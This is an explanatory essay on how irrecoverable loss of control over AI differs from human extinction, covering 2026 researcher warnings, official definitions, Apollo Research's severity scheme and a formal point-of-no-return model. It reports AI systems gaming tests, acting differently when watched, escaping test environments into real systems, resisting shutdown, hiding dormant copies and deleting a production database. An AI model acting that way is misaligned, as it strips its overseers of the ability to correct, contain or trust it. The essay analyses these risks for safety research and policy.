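# Irrecoverable loss of control over AI and human extinction: two catastrophes, two dates and the point of no return

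## Two events that warnings about AI often treat as one

Researchers who warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually have one of two catastrophes in mind. One is irrecoverable loss of control, in which nobody can correct, restrain or switch off AI systems and there is no plausible way to regain control. The other is human extinction, the death of every human being. The two are connected, since AI systems that nobody can stop might kill people or let them die, but they are different events. Humanity could lose control years before the last death, or without any deaths at all. It could also die out from a weapon that people had designed with AI's help, while every AI system still did as its users told it.

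In September 2026 these dangers moved from specialist forums to the front pages, and much of the coverage ran them together.

### The September 2026 warnings

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, after three years of training models there and at its rival OpenAI. In a thread on X, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted the line the next morning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people intend), agreed with Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he replied, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

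Both men were writing about extinction, but over different periods. The end of the decade was about four years away, while Hubinger allowed ten years. Axios summarised the warnings as being about "this decade". According to a BBC report that GDN Online reprinted, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", worried about what they might become if they began to improve themselves, and did not spell out how humanity would be wiped out. He gave a probability of death but no date for the loss of control that would presumably come first.

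Coxon did give a date for that. In a Wall Street Journal interview, which To Vima reprinted, he said that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", meaning the end of 2027. His two remarks therefore put a few years between things getting out of control and death. They support only a tentative reading, because in the thread Coxon was reporting what his colleagues believe could happen, and in the interview he was describing the most aggressive scenarios. "Out of control" also leaves open whether anyone could get control back. Still, he does not seem to picture both happening on the same day.

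Paul Christiano's warning was instead about losing control of AI. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and on 9 September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he described a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If developers build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without better alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and that "most people could die" as a result. He presents the deaths as only a possible result of losing control. The death of most people would also not be extinction. If one person in a hundred survived, some eighty million people would still be alive. His statement ends with risk figures of 4% over one year and 15% over three, but doesn't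 specify which event they refer to, though the rest of the text is about loss of control.

Christiano has made this distinction before. In April 2023 he published separate estimates for people dying and for humanity ending up with a bad future, and the Longterm Wiki highlights the difference in its summary of the post. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) leaves the distinction out. It presents Christiano as one of the two pioneers and quotes "Most people could die" without the "if" clause that came before it. The other pioneer, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, did warn of extinction.

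Shortening a quotation can obscure the difference between the two events. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) ends the quotation at "extinction". The shortened sentence is only about extinction, whereas someone who expects humanity to live on in permanent subjection could also agree with the full one. The survey that Nolan cites for comparison, which the research group AI Impacts ran among machine learning researchers in 2022, has the same ambiguity because it asked about extinction or similarly severe outcomes in a single question.

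The field's slang makes this worse. "P(doom)" is a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Estimates for different events then appear side by side. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, for example, puts Hubinger's figure for human extinction alongside a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that doesn't specify an outcome.

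The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for longer than most, joins the two events deliberately because it thinks loss of control leads to extinction. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Elsewhere MIRI calls human extinction the default unless governments step in, and quotes a report that the consultancy Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department, in which loss of control "could pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". On this view, the two events are the beginning and end of a single process. That may be right, but it needs its own argument because it is a claim about what AI systems would do once nobody could stop them.

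The warnings also met with disbelief. Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. That is a fair point against confident predictions of short timelines. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, says Coxon's thread spread because fear sells. That may well explain its reach, but it has little bearing on whether the warning is true.

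### Misaligned AI, takeover and takeoff

An AI system is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. A "goal" here is whatever outcome the system's behaviour keeps steering towards as circumstances change, and it need not involve any feeling or wish.

Misalignment can arise because nobody writes those goals in code. Marks explains that developers cannot program an AI to behave as they would like, and that their methods nudge it towards better behaviour without robustly aligning it. In reinforcement learning, for example, the developer's software sets the system a task, scores the result, and adjusts the system to make whatever earned a high score more likely. But different goals can earn the same score. Suppose the task is to repair a program and the score comes from automated tests. A system that aims to produce a working program will score well, but so will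 one that aims only to make the tests pass. The second system will keep repairing programs until it meets a case where tampering with the tests is easier. If the two behave alike throughout training, the developer cannot tell from the scores which one training has produced.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Nobody had asked the models to do this. These failures of control were far from irrecoverable, because people noticed them and could respond. Both companies paused some evaluations and added monitoring. Such failures may become harder to notice. An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models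 are becoming so good at recognising when people are watching them that good behaviour in a test is less and less informative. The same researcher fears processes that would steer the world beyond human control towards "a bad or nonexistent future", a phrase that could cover both irrecoverable loss of control and extinction.

Getting from a wrong goal to a struggle for power takes a further argument, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out in 2008 and the philosopher Bostrom later named instrumental convergence. Almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, and a system can't reach its goal if someone has switched it off. So a capable planner will tend to gather resources, keep itself running and stop others from interfering, whatever its ultimate goal. Hinton says bluntly in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains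 how humanity could end*, that even with no bad actor involved, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Christiano adds that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to undermine human control, gather power and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals that were merely correlated with reward.

The instrumental convergence argument applies to systems that plan ahead in pursuit of open-ended goals. A system that finishes a small task and stops has little use for power. The argument also concerns most *possible* goals, whereas developers select heavily among goals and may select well enough. The usual answer is that companies are deliberately building long-running agents because those are the useful ones, and that nobody can yet check which goals the selection has produced. Even if the argument is completely right,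 it shows only that these AI systems would have a reason to get people out of the way. They could do that by killing people, but deceiving them, locking them out of the machines or making them dependent might work just as well. Instrumental convergence therefore supports predictions of a loss of control much more directly than predictions of extinction.

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power, against human wishes. According to Axios, AI would first need to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding what it is doing, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The case for worrying about takeover does not depend on one scenario. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*,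 Christiano said that almost any single factor on his list could be removed and some risk would remain. People might also lose control without a takeover, by handing it over a little at a time.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It depends heavily on recursive self-improvement. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code* defines this as the point where a model designs and builds its own successor with little human input. Anthropic has warned that this might raise the risk of "humans losing control over AI systems" (quoted in 6abc's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*).

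Self-improvement speeds up if research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. Suppose one improvement doubles how much research AI systems can do in a month. If the next improvement of that size takes less than twice as much research to find, it arrives sooner than the last one did, and the pace keeps rising as long as this holds. If it takes more than twice as much, progress slows, even if AI does all the research. Experiments also need chips, which better software does not by itself produce. Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain but thinks the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, the six months after AI research is fully automated could bring more algorithmic progress than the years since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

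This is notable because Christiano, as Semafor mentions, long expected a relatively gradual takeoff. In a 2018 essay, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be faster growth than the world economy has ever seen. The fast takeoff Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence* (2014) takes minutes, hours or days.

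### Existential catastrophe

The philosophical term "existential risk" covers both extinction and a permanent loss of control. In 2002 Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk where an adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition covers outcomes with survivors. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

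Ord sorts these catastrophes by what remains afterwards. Extinction leaves nobody, and unrecoverable collapse leaves people without civilisation or any way to rebuild it. In an unrecoverable dystopia, both people and civilisation remain, but in a terrible form that nobody can escape. Ord allows for dystopias that none of the inhabitants want, and a world under misaligned AI could easily be one.

Irrecoverable loss of control over AI belongs in the same class of catastrophe as human extinction, even if nobody dies. Suppose everyone now alive reaches old age in comfort, under AI systems that no one can overrule. Humanity could then do only what the systems' goals happened to allow. If those goals were indifferent to people, the comfort would last only as long as it did not conflict with them. Mistakes would also become permanent. Human tyrannies have ended because the ruler died, the soldiers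 stopped obeying or a neighbour invaded, but AI systems do not age, can copy themselves and may not need soldiers.

There are two reasonable objections. The first is that the systems might govern well, in which case humanity would have lost control but perhaps kept most of its potential. Someone who still calls that a catastrophe has to hold that governing ourselves is a large part of that potential, which is a respectable view but not one everyone shares. The second objection concerns whose interests count. Ord gives great weight to the generations who might live over the coming millennia, and by that measure extinction and a permanent dystopia are almost equally bad, since both forfeit nearly all of that future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will think extinction far worse, because it would kill eight billion people while a dystopia might kill none. A reader therefore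 can't easily tell from the term "existential catastrophe" which of the two a warning is about.

### Three dates

A person bitten by a rabid dog can feel well for weeks. A vaccine given early in that time works, but once symptoms begin it is almost always too late, and death usually follows within a couple of weeks. So the last day on which treatment would have helped, when the patient still feels well, comes before the day the disease takes hold and the day of death.

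Warnings about AI involve the same kinds of date. The earliest is the last chance to act, or the point of no return, a phrase that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has applied to AI. After it, nothing a given group of people can still do gives them a meaningful chance of preventing or reversing the outcome. The next is the date on which humanity irrecoverably loses control, and the last is the date of the final human death. Unlike a rabies patient, humanity might survive indefinitely after losing control, in which case the last date would never come.

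"AI doom by 2030" could refer to any of these. Coxon gave one possible date for things being out of control and another for everyone being dead. Neither he nor Hubinger nor Christiano named a last date for preventing it. But Christiano asks developers to slow down where necessary and governments to coordinate, which would make little sense if he thought that date had already passed.

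## What makes a loss of control irrecoverable

Nobody can put a date on an irrecoverable loss of control without first defining it. People use "loss of control" for anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to the permanent subjection of humanity. Official definitions differ almost as widely, and most leave open whether control could be regained.

### The official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the strictest wording. It covers scenarios where nobody controls some general-purpose AI system any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead used the condition "no clear path to regaining control". Casper and Mindermann (2026) kept that older phrase in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research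 agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

"No clear path" describes what people can see at the time, whereas "extremely costly or impossible" describes their actual prospects. People who see no clear path to regaining control may still find one later. But the second, newer phrase covers both people who could regain control, though only with terrible losses, and people who never could. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates these cases because an emergency plan is useful only where recovery is possible. Gruetzemacher adds that the impossible cases need not end in extinction. Some would be dystopias and others would push humanity to the margins, with no prospect of change.

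The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, sets a much lower bar. Its loss-of-control risks arise from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even briefly. Harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse is only one of six features that the Code says add to a systemic risk, and a risk can qualify without it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, covers situations where human oversight fails to "adequately constrain" an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It doesn't require the failure to be permanent either, and much of its advice is about containing such failures.

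The widest definition is in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough for a "loss-of-control scenario". The list includes subverting a shutdown mechanism, but also behaving contrary to an operator's instructions. Read literally, that covers a model that writes 120 words when its operator asked for 100. None of the seven depends on whether anybody can undo the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* does include reversal in its definition, which requires that the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" the outcome. But an operator is one person or organisation, and somebody else may still be able to shut the system down.

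Most of this breadth is justified, because regulators and emergency planners need to hear about a failure while someone can still respond to it. The European Code, for example, gives a company five days to report that a model has copied its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) out of secure storage. A rule that applied only to irreversible cases would produce reports that came too late to act on. But "loss of control" now covers both everyday events and one that has never happened. Somani and colleagues ask governments to agree on a definition, and note that there is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

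### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, compared many of these definitions and found no consensus. They also found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They plotted these 12 by severity (how many people a scenario affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it would be to interrupt the harm once it had begun).

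They derived three degrees of loss of control from the plot. A "deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain, as when a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one such scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and hospitals and ports barely function, until people take the systems offline and slowly recover. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and the standard example is human extinction.

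Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, an inflation-adjusted American government threshold for national-level events. None of the 12 scenarios fell below it. Eight were bounded, including engineered pandemics, a war and infrastructure failures. The other four were extinctions.

The plot has a weakness that matters a good deal for telling loss of control apart from extinction. Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same damage estimate for both axes. If *d* is the damage in dollars, a scenario's score on each axis is

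100 × log₁₀(*d*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

which gives 62 for the $1.4 billion threshold and 100 for $550 trillion, the top of the scale. Every scenario therefore scores the same for severity as for persistence, and all 12 lie on one diagonal line. Now suppose that AI systems took control for good, killed nobody and kept the economy growing. The loss would be as persistent as a loss can be, but the economic damage might be slight. The formula would put this world near the bottom left corner, in the company of the deleted database.

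Stix and colleagues did not plot such a world. They left human disempowerment out of scope because of its "uncertain nature", and counted only negative outcomes as scenarios. Their upper boundary seems to allow for it, since they describe that boundary as the point at which "humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense". Yet Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the same work, explains the strict degree of loss of control only in terms of extinction. People who survive without control therefore have no clear place in the scheme, because they are not extinct but nobody can contain what has happened to them.

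Stix and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call their boundaries inexact and say that extinction may stand out among the concrete scenarios because its harm is so easy to calculate. The three degrees are useful for deciding how alarmed to be about an incident, but less useful for asking how long people might survive after losing control, because permanent loss appears only in the class where everyone is already dead.

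### Who loses control, and who could regain it

Part of the trouble is that people define loss of control without having defined control, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense always belongs to someone and exists at some level. A government may control a situation in which its citizens have lost control, and a person can lose control over something minor while keeping it over what matters more.

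A loss of control over AI is irrecoverable only if humanity as a whole loses control. When thieves steal a model, the developer loses control of it, but the thieves may gain it. As long as any person, company or government can effectively direct the AI systems or shut them down, humanity has not lost control of them, however badly the people in charge behave. The control at stake is the ability to stop or correct machines, which people have today. Some critics object that humanity never had control in the first place and so can't lose it. Nobody does steer the species, but that is a broader kind of control than the ability to stop or correct machines.

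The systems must also have enough power to override people on the matters that decide humanity's future. Having the means to take that power is not enough, so Apollo's "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could trigger a disaster, comes before the loss of control.

A loss of control should count as recoverable if any people could regain control with whatever they have left, including AI systems that still obey them. Recovery through luck should count too. If the runaway systems were likely to break down by themselves within a century, humanity would have a fair chance of regaining control. But the recovery has to last. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI, for instance by cutting off its data centres, networks and power, from neutralising it. A contained system might have left dormant copies on other devices, and if people restored the power before finding those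 copies, they would lose control again.

Recovering control could do enormous harm. The most drastic measures that Gruetzemacher considers include shutting down the power supply and industrial production, which could affect life support for billions of people. If enough people survived to run a society, they would still have recovered control, despite the harm. But the prospect of such harm also affects whether anyone would attempt recovery. The chance of recovery is roughly the chance that people try multiplied by the chance that it works if they do. For example, if a worldwide shutdown had a 50% chance of working, but there were only a 2% chance that governments would order it, the chance of recovery by that route would be 1%.

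Whether a loss is irrecoverable therefore depends on people's preparations as well as the AI's capabilities. Gruetzemacher argues that reserves of food and medicine would make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, and that human-controlled physical cut-offs at power plants would make it more likely to succeed. Measures like these could make recovery extremely costly rather than impossible. The idea is to rely on physical limits that even a superintelligent system can't get round. This assumes that people put the cut-offs in place before they need them and that the AI can't talk anyone out of using them.

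A workable convention is that no plausible path to recovery remains when the chance of ever regaining control is below about 1%. Requiring certainty would be too strict, since there is nearly always some far-fetched way to recover. The 1% figure is arbitrary, and a 5% threshold would date the loss somewhat earlier in the same course of events.

Humanity has irrecoverably lost control when two conditions both hold. First, AI systems that can override people on the matters that decide humanity's future are operating outside anyone's effective control. Second, the chance that any people will ever lastingly regain that control, by any means and at any sacrifice short of their own extinction, is negligible.

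### Hard cases

Humanity could permanently lose control of an AI agent while keeping control of its own future. This would happen if an agent that wasn't especially capable escaped onto the internet and nobody could ever delete the last copy. Such a case is not far from reality. The Singapore Consensus mentions existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and reports a fear among scientists of "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". Taken literally, the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control would apply to the escaped agent, because a general-purpose system would be running outside anyone's control with no possibility of regaining it. But humanity could still govern itself, just as Australia does despite never having managed to get rid of its cane toads. This might no longer be true if the agent became much more capable.

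Under a dictator whose AI systems obey every order, billions of people might never again have a say in anything. That could well be an unrecoverable dystopia in Ord's sense, but it is not a loss of control to AI, because a human controls the systems. It could become one if the dictator knows the world only through reports that the systems write, because the systems may then in effect be choosing the orders they receive. If the dictator dies while the systems go on enforcing the last orders, and no successor can change those orders, humanity loses control that day.

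People might also hand over their decisions freely. If every country held a fair and well-informed vote to let AI systems run its affairs, and no later vote could undo it, the result would be an irrecoverable loss of control, but not an AI takeover, because people chose it. Their consent matters for whether anyone wronged them, but it wouldn't help them, or grandchildren who never voted, to change course. Chin and colleagues likewise count the inability to change one's goals as a way of losing control. If an ordinary majority could take the decisions back, people would only have delegated them. That difference may be hard to see after fifty years if people still have the legal right to take the decisions back but no longer know how to run the power grid.

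If an AI guardian looks after people well but nobody can overrule it, whether people have lost control depends on the definition. Chin and colleagues describe three kinds of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales has distinguished. AI systems might dominate people, leave them unable to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in determining humanity's future. The guardian disenfranchises people, but they can still get most of what they want. On Chin and colleagues' definition, they might keep a fair amount of control, because they still set goals and achieve them. On the definition above, they have lost control irrecoverably. Whether that loss is a catastrophe is a separate question. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued that control is not always good, since control over other people can amount to slavery.

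A guardian and a very capable servant look exactly alike as long as the system's goals match what people want. In principle, people can tell which one they have by asking for something the system considers bad for people, such as its own retirement. If the system would reliably step down, people were in control all along.

The last case is a collapse that brings down the AI as well. Suppose that AI systems wreck the world's infrastructure and then fail themselves, because no one is left to supply their data centres with electricity and spare parts. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and in that sense the survivors have lost almost all control. They live by farming and may never rebuild civilisation, which would be an existential catastrophe. But no AI system is still operating, so the loss of control to AI, though real,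 has ended.

That verdict assumes the systems are gone. If working copies remain on disks in the abandoned data centres and would restart when the power returned, the survivors are safe only while they do without electricity. They regain lasting control only once they can find and destroy the copies.

### Control and survival

Control and survival can come apart in both directions, which gives four possible situations.

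| | Humanity alive | Humanity extinct |
|---|---|---|
| **Control kept** | People use very capable AI systems and can still correct them or switch them off. | People start a war or release an engineered virus that kills everyone, perhaps with the help of an obedient AI. There is no AI takeover. |
| **Control irrecoverably lost** | People live on under AI systems that nobody can overrule. | Misaligned AI systems take over, and later kill everyone or let them die. |

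In the top right cell, "kept" means that people had control when they set off the disaster. Any AI systems still running after the last death would be outside anyone's control, but the extinction would have caused that loss of control rather than resulted from it. Research that makes AI more obedient does little to prevent this outcome, because an AI that did exactly as its users asked would also help them with the virus.

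The International AI Safety Report mentions outcomes as severe as "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity", a phrase that covers both cells of the bottom row. The interval is the time humanity spends in the bottom left cell before moving to the bottom right. It could be very short if the AI systems killed people as they took control.

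## What a point of no return is

People could still be running the world on the day they lose their last realistic chance of keeping control of it. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) called this day the point of no return and defined it as the day when those trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it by much. He argued that people asking when AI will take over should try to predict this day, rather than the day they usually picture, when AI systems hold firm political control, order humans about and monopolise violence. He thought the point of no return might come years before the usual milestones, such as the release of a superhuman AI or the first four-year period in which world output doubles.

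### Too late before anything has happened

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent but not yet released it. Nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own versions and will release them, because there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Only another misaligned system would be strong enough to oppose the released ones. The AI systems might still need years to conquer the world, but nobody could stop them.

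Another example involves no superhuman AI. Weaker systems spread through the economy and growth begins to speed up. The systems' abilities improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe, and the systems are so profitable that attempts to slow them down, or to keep them out of positions of power, meet too much political opposition to succeed. People then wish they had done the safety research sooner, or built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

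In the remaining example, AI is very capable only at persuasion. Political factions with more money and data than anyone else use it so well that public debate breaks down, and no government or company will take a warning about AI seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the people giving the warnings might fall out with each other, or get worse at working out what is true.

The unreleased agent is the most convincing example, because the people in it have run out of time and can't get any more. In the other two, people can't agree or can't think clearly, and those problems may be temporary. Electorates have changed their minds about profitable industries before, such as tobacco.

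Kokotajlo quotes a similar point that Ord had made about existential risks in general. The effects of climate change can arrive long after it is too late to avoid them, so "we should focus on the time of action" rather than the time of the event.

This matters most for plans that take years to produce results. Suppose someone expects an AI takeover in ten years and begins six years of training to help prevent it. They will finish four years before the takeover, but if the point of no return comes in five years, they will finish a year too late to help. Kokotajlo was writing partly for people in this position, and he thought short timelines counted heavily against slow career plans.

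How much the date should count against a slower plan depends on how sure someone is of the date. A plan that does three times as much good as the alternative, but has only a 60% chance of paying off in time, is still better on average. Kokotajlo added a note to the post pointing out that AI isn't the only danger with a deadline. Someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should also consider when it might become too late to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

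### The falling ball

The post also appeared on LessWrong, an internet forum where people have long discussed AI risk. In the forum's review of 2020 posts, one reviewer accepted the central claim, since something can only be prevented before it happens. But the reviewer accused Kokotajlo of the mind projection fallacy, mistaking a feature of one's own reasoning for a feature of the world. In the comments on *The date of AI Takeover*, the reviewer argued that an AI takeover would happen on a definite day, which a historian could record, whereas a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions.

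The reviewer's example was a 1 kg ball falling towards the ground. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on how someone might stop it.

Suppose someone drops a 1 kg ball from a height of 44.1 metres. Ignoring air resistance, it gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second and lands after 3 seconds. Only a net can stop it, and the net breaks if the ball's momentum (its mass times its speed) is too great. After *t* seconds the momentum is 9.8*t* kg·m/s, so a net that holds 19.6 kg·m/s can catch the ball at any time in the first 2 seconds. After that the ball is certain to hit the ground, although at 2 seconds it is still 24.5 metres up. A net that holds 29.4 kg·m/s can catch the ball at any time before it lands, so with that net there is no point of no return.

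The strength of the net determines the point of no return, so it would be odd, as the reviewer says, to treat that point as an existing fact and use it to decide how strong a net to buy. Nets also take time to fetch. If someone needs 1.5 seconds to get the weaker net into position, they have to start within half a second of the drop, just as the trainee in the earlier example has to finish training before the knowledge is useful.

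The reviewer also objected that influence over the future is lost gradually, and that anyone as pessimistic about AI as Kokotajlo should think most of it is already gone. In the reviewer's view, some was lost when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work to focus on alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo had written that the loss might take several years and might already have begun. The reviewer thought he had treated this as an afterthought, when it was the underlying situation that any single date could only approximate.

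Kokotajlo agreed with almost all of this but denied having made the mistake. He had tied the point of no return to a "we", a group of people with some influence to lose. He had also meant to measure the loss against the influence the group has now, so by definition the point could not lie in the past. It comes when "what little influence we have left mostly dries up". Another commenter defended the post as a simplified model, using the film *Armageddon* as an comparison. The heroes' deadline for blowing up the asteroid comes before the impact, and anyone who confuses the two will make useless plans. The reviewer replied that an author using a simplified model should tell readers so.

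The reviewer is right that a date means little without a group and a list of possible actions. Anyone who gives a date should therefore specify both, because people still have to decide how soon to act. Kokotajlo's warning against planning for the day of the takeover still holds.

### A definition with the missing parts filled in

Take a group *G* and a set of actions *A*. Let *V*(*t*) be the best chance, over all the plans that *G* could find and carry out from time *t* using the actions in *A*, of lastingly keeping or regaining control. Then choose a threshold *θ* below which a chance no longer counts as meaningful. The point of no return is the first time after which *V* stays below the threshold:

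*T* = inf { *t* : *V*(*s*) < *θ* for all *s* ≥ *t* }

If *V* never falls below *θ* for good, there is no point of no return.

A plan counts only if *G* could find it. The commenter who defended Kokotajlo noted that without some such limit it would never be too late, because it would always be physically possible for somebody to type in the source code of a friendly superintelligence, even though nobody knows what that code is.

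*G* must also be able to carry out the plan, which for a large group includes getting its members to agree. If governments are very unlikely to order a worldwide shutdown, that option adds little to *V*, however well it would work.

*V* can go up as well as down. AI systems may become harder to stop as they grow more capable, but researchers may also learn how to align them, or an accident may frighten governments into acting. On average, though, waiting can't improve *V*, because waiting a year and then doing whatever looks best is itself a plan, and is already included in *V*. *V* rises only when the group has good luck it could not have counted on.

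This limits how likely a nearly hopeless position is to recover. If *V* is now *v*, the chance that it ever climbs back to *θ* is at most *v*/*θ*. If the chance were higher, the group could wait for the recovery and then act, which would give it an overall chance of success greater than *v*. But *v* is by definition the best chance it has. With *V* at 1% and a threshold of 10%, for example, the chance of ever recovering is at most one in ten.

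The definition differs from Kokotajlo's in one respect. *V* is the chance that people end up with control, whoever brings it about, whereas he asked how much difference a particular group can make. A small charity might have no influence over AI, yet its *V* would be high if governments were about to deal with the problem without its help. Influence in Kokotajlo's sense is *V* minus the chance of success if the group did nothing. Someone choosing a career needs to know that difference, but *V* is more useful for dating a catastrophe, because a charity can become irrelevant while people still have a good chance of ending up with control.

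### How the date moves

The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the definition. Each is the value of *V* for a particular group and set of actions. In this example, all three columns keep falling after year 5, and AI systems take irrecoverable control in year 7.

| Years from now | Governments and AI companies together, any action | The same group, but no forced shutdowns | One AI company alone |
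|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 60% | 35% | 15% |
| 2 | 40% | 8% | 6% |
| 3 | 42% | 14% | 4% |
| 4 | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| 5 | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| **Point of no return, 10% threshold** | year 5 | year 4 | year 2 |
| **Point of no return, 20% threshold** | year 4 | year 2 | year 1 |

One course of events therefore has points of no return in years 1, 2, 4 and 5, all of them correct. A company acting alone reaches its point of no return three years before governments and companies that act together and are willing to do anything. If that larger group rules out forced shutdowns, its point of no return comes one year earlier at the 10% threshold and two years earlier at the 20% threshold.

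Without forced shutdowns, the larger group's chance falls to 8% in year 2 and recovers to 14% in year 3, perhaps because a serious accident has made agreement easier. Anyone who announced in year 2 that it was too late would have been wrong under the 10% threshold but right under the 20% one. To exclude temporary dips, the definition requires *V* to stay below the threshold.

Two people who agree completely about AI can also give different dates because they disagree about politics. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Someone who thinks governments could agree to such a delay will count it as an available action and probably put the point of no return later than someone who thinks the idea is hopeless. If a campaign made the delay achievable, the actual point of no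 return would move later too.

### The same idea in engineering

Control engineers deal with this kind of boundary routinely. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin did much to develop, starts from a description of how a system changes, which controls are available and which states are acceptable. The viability kernel is the set of starting states from which at least one way of using the controls keeps the system in acceptable states forever. A system outside the kernel can still be in an acceptable state.

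A car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a wall, with no room to swerve. If its brakes can slow it by 7.5 metres per second every second, it needs 30² / (2 × 7.5) = 60 metres to stop. Fifty metres from the wall, the car is undamaged and the driver has full use of the pedals, but the crash is already unavoidable. With brakes a third stronger, the car would need only 45 metres, so the driver could still stop in time from the same place.

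Since people might lose control of AI and then regain it, the definition needs reachability as well as viability. Reachability theory identifies the states from which some use of the controls can bring a system to a chosen target. When chance plays a part, engineers can calculate the best achievable probability of success from each state. *V* is such a probability, and the point of no return is the moment when a society permanently enters states where it is too low.

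Engineers can do the calculation because they have equations for the car, but nobody has equations for how AI developers, governments and AI systems will behave. These theories can therefore define a point of no return precisely, but they don't help much in estimating its date.

### Extinction debt

In ecology, a species can be doomed generations before it dies out. Tilman and colleagues (1994), in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, modelled species that compete for patches of habitat. In their model, even moderate habitat destruction can make it certain that the dominant competitor in the remaining patches will die out. The extinction comes generations later, so they called it a debt. Destroying more habitat dooms more species, in order from the best competitors to the poorest. The best competitors go first because in the model they are the slowest to colonise new patches.

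For the best competitor, the standard equation of this kind of model is

d*p*/d*t* = *cp*(1 − *D* − *p*) − *mp*

where *p* is the share of all patches that the species occupies, *D* is the share that people have destroyed, *c* is the rate of colonisation and *m* is the rate at which local populations die out. The species settles at *p* = 1 − *D* − *m*/*c* if that number is above zero, and otherwise disappears.

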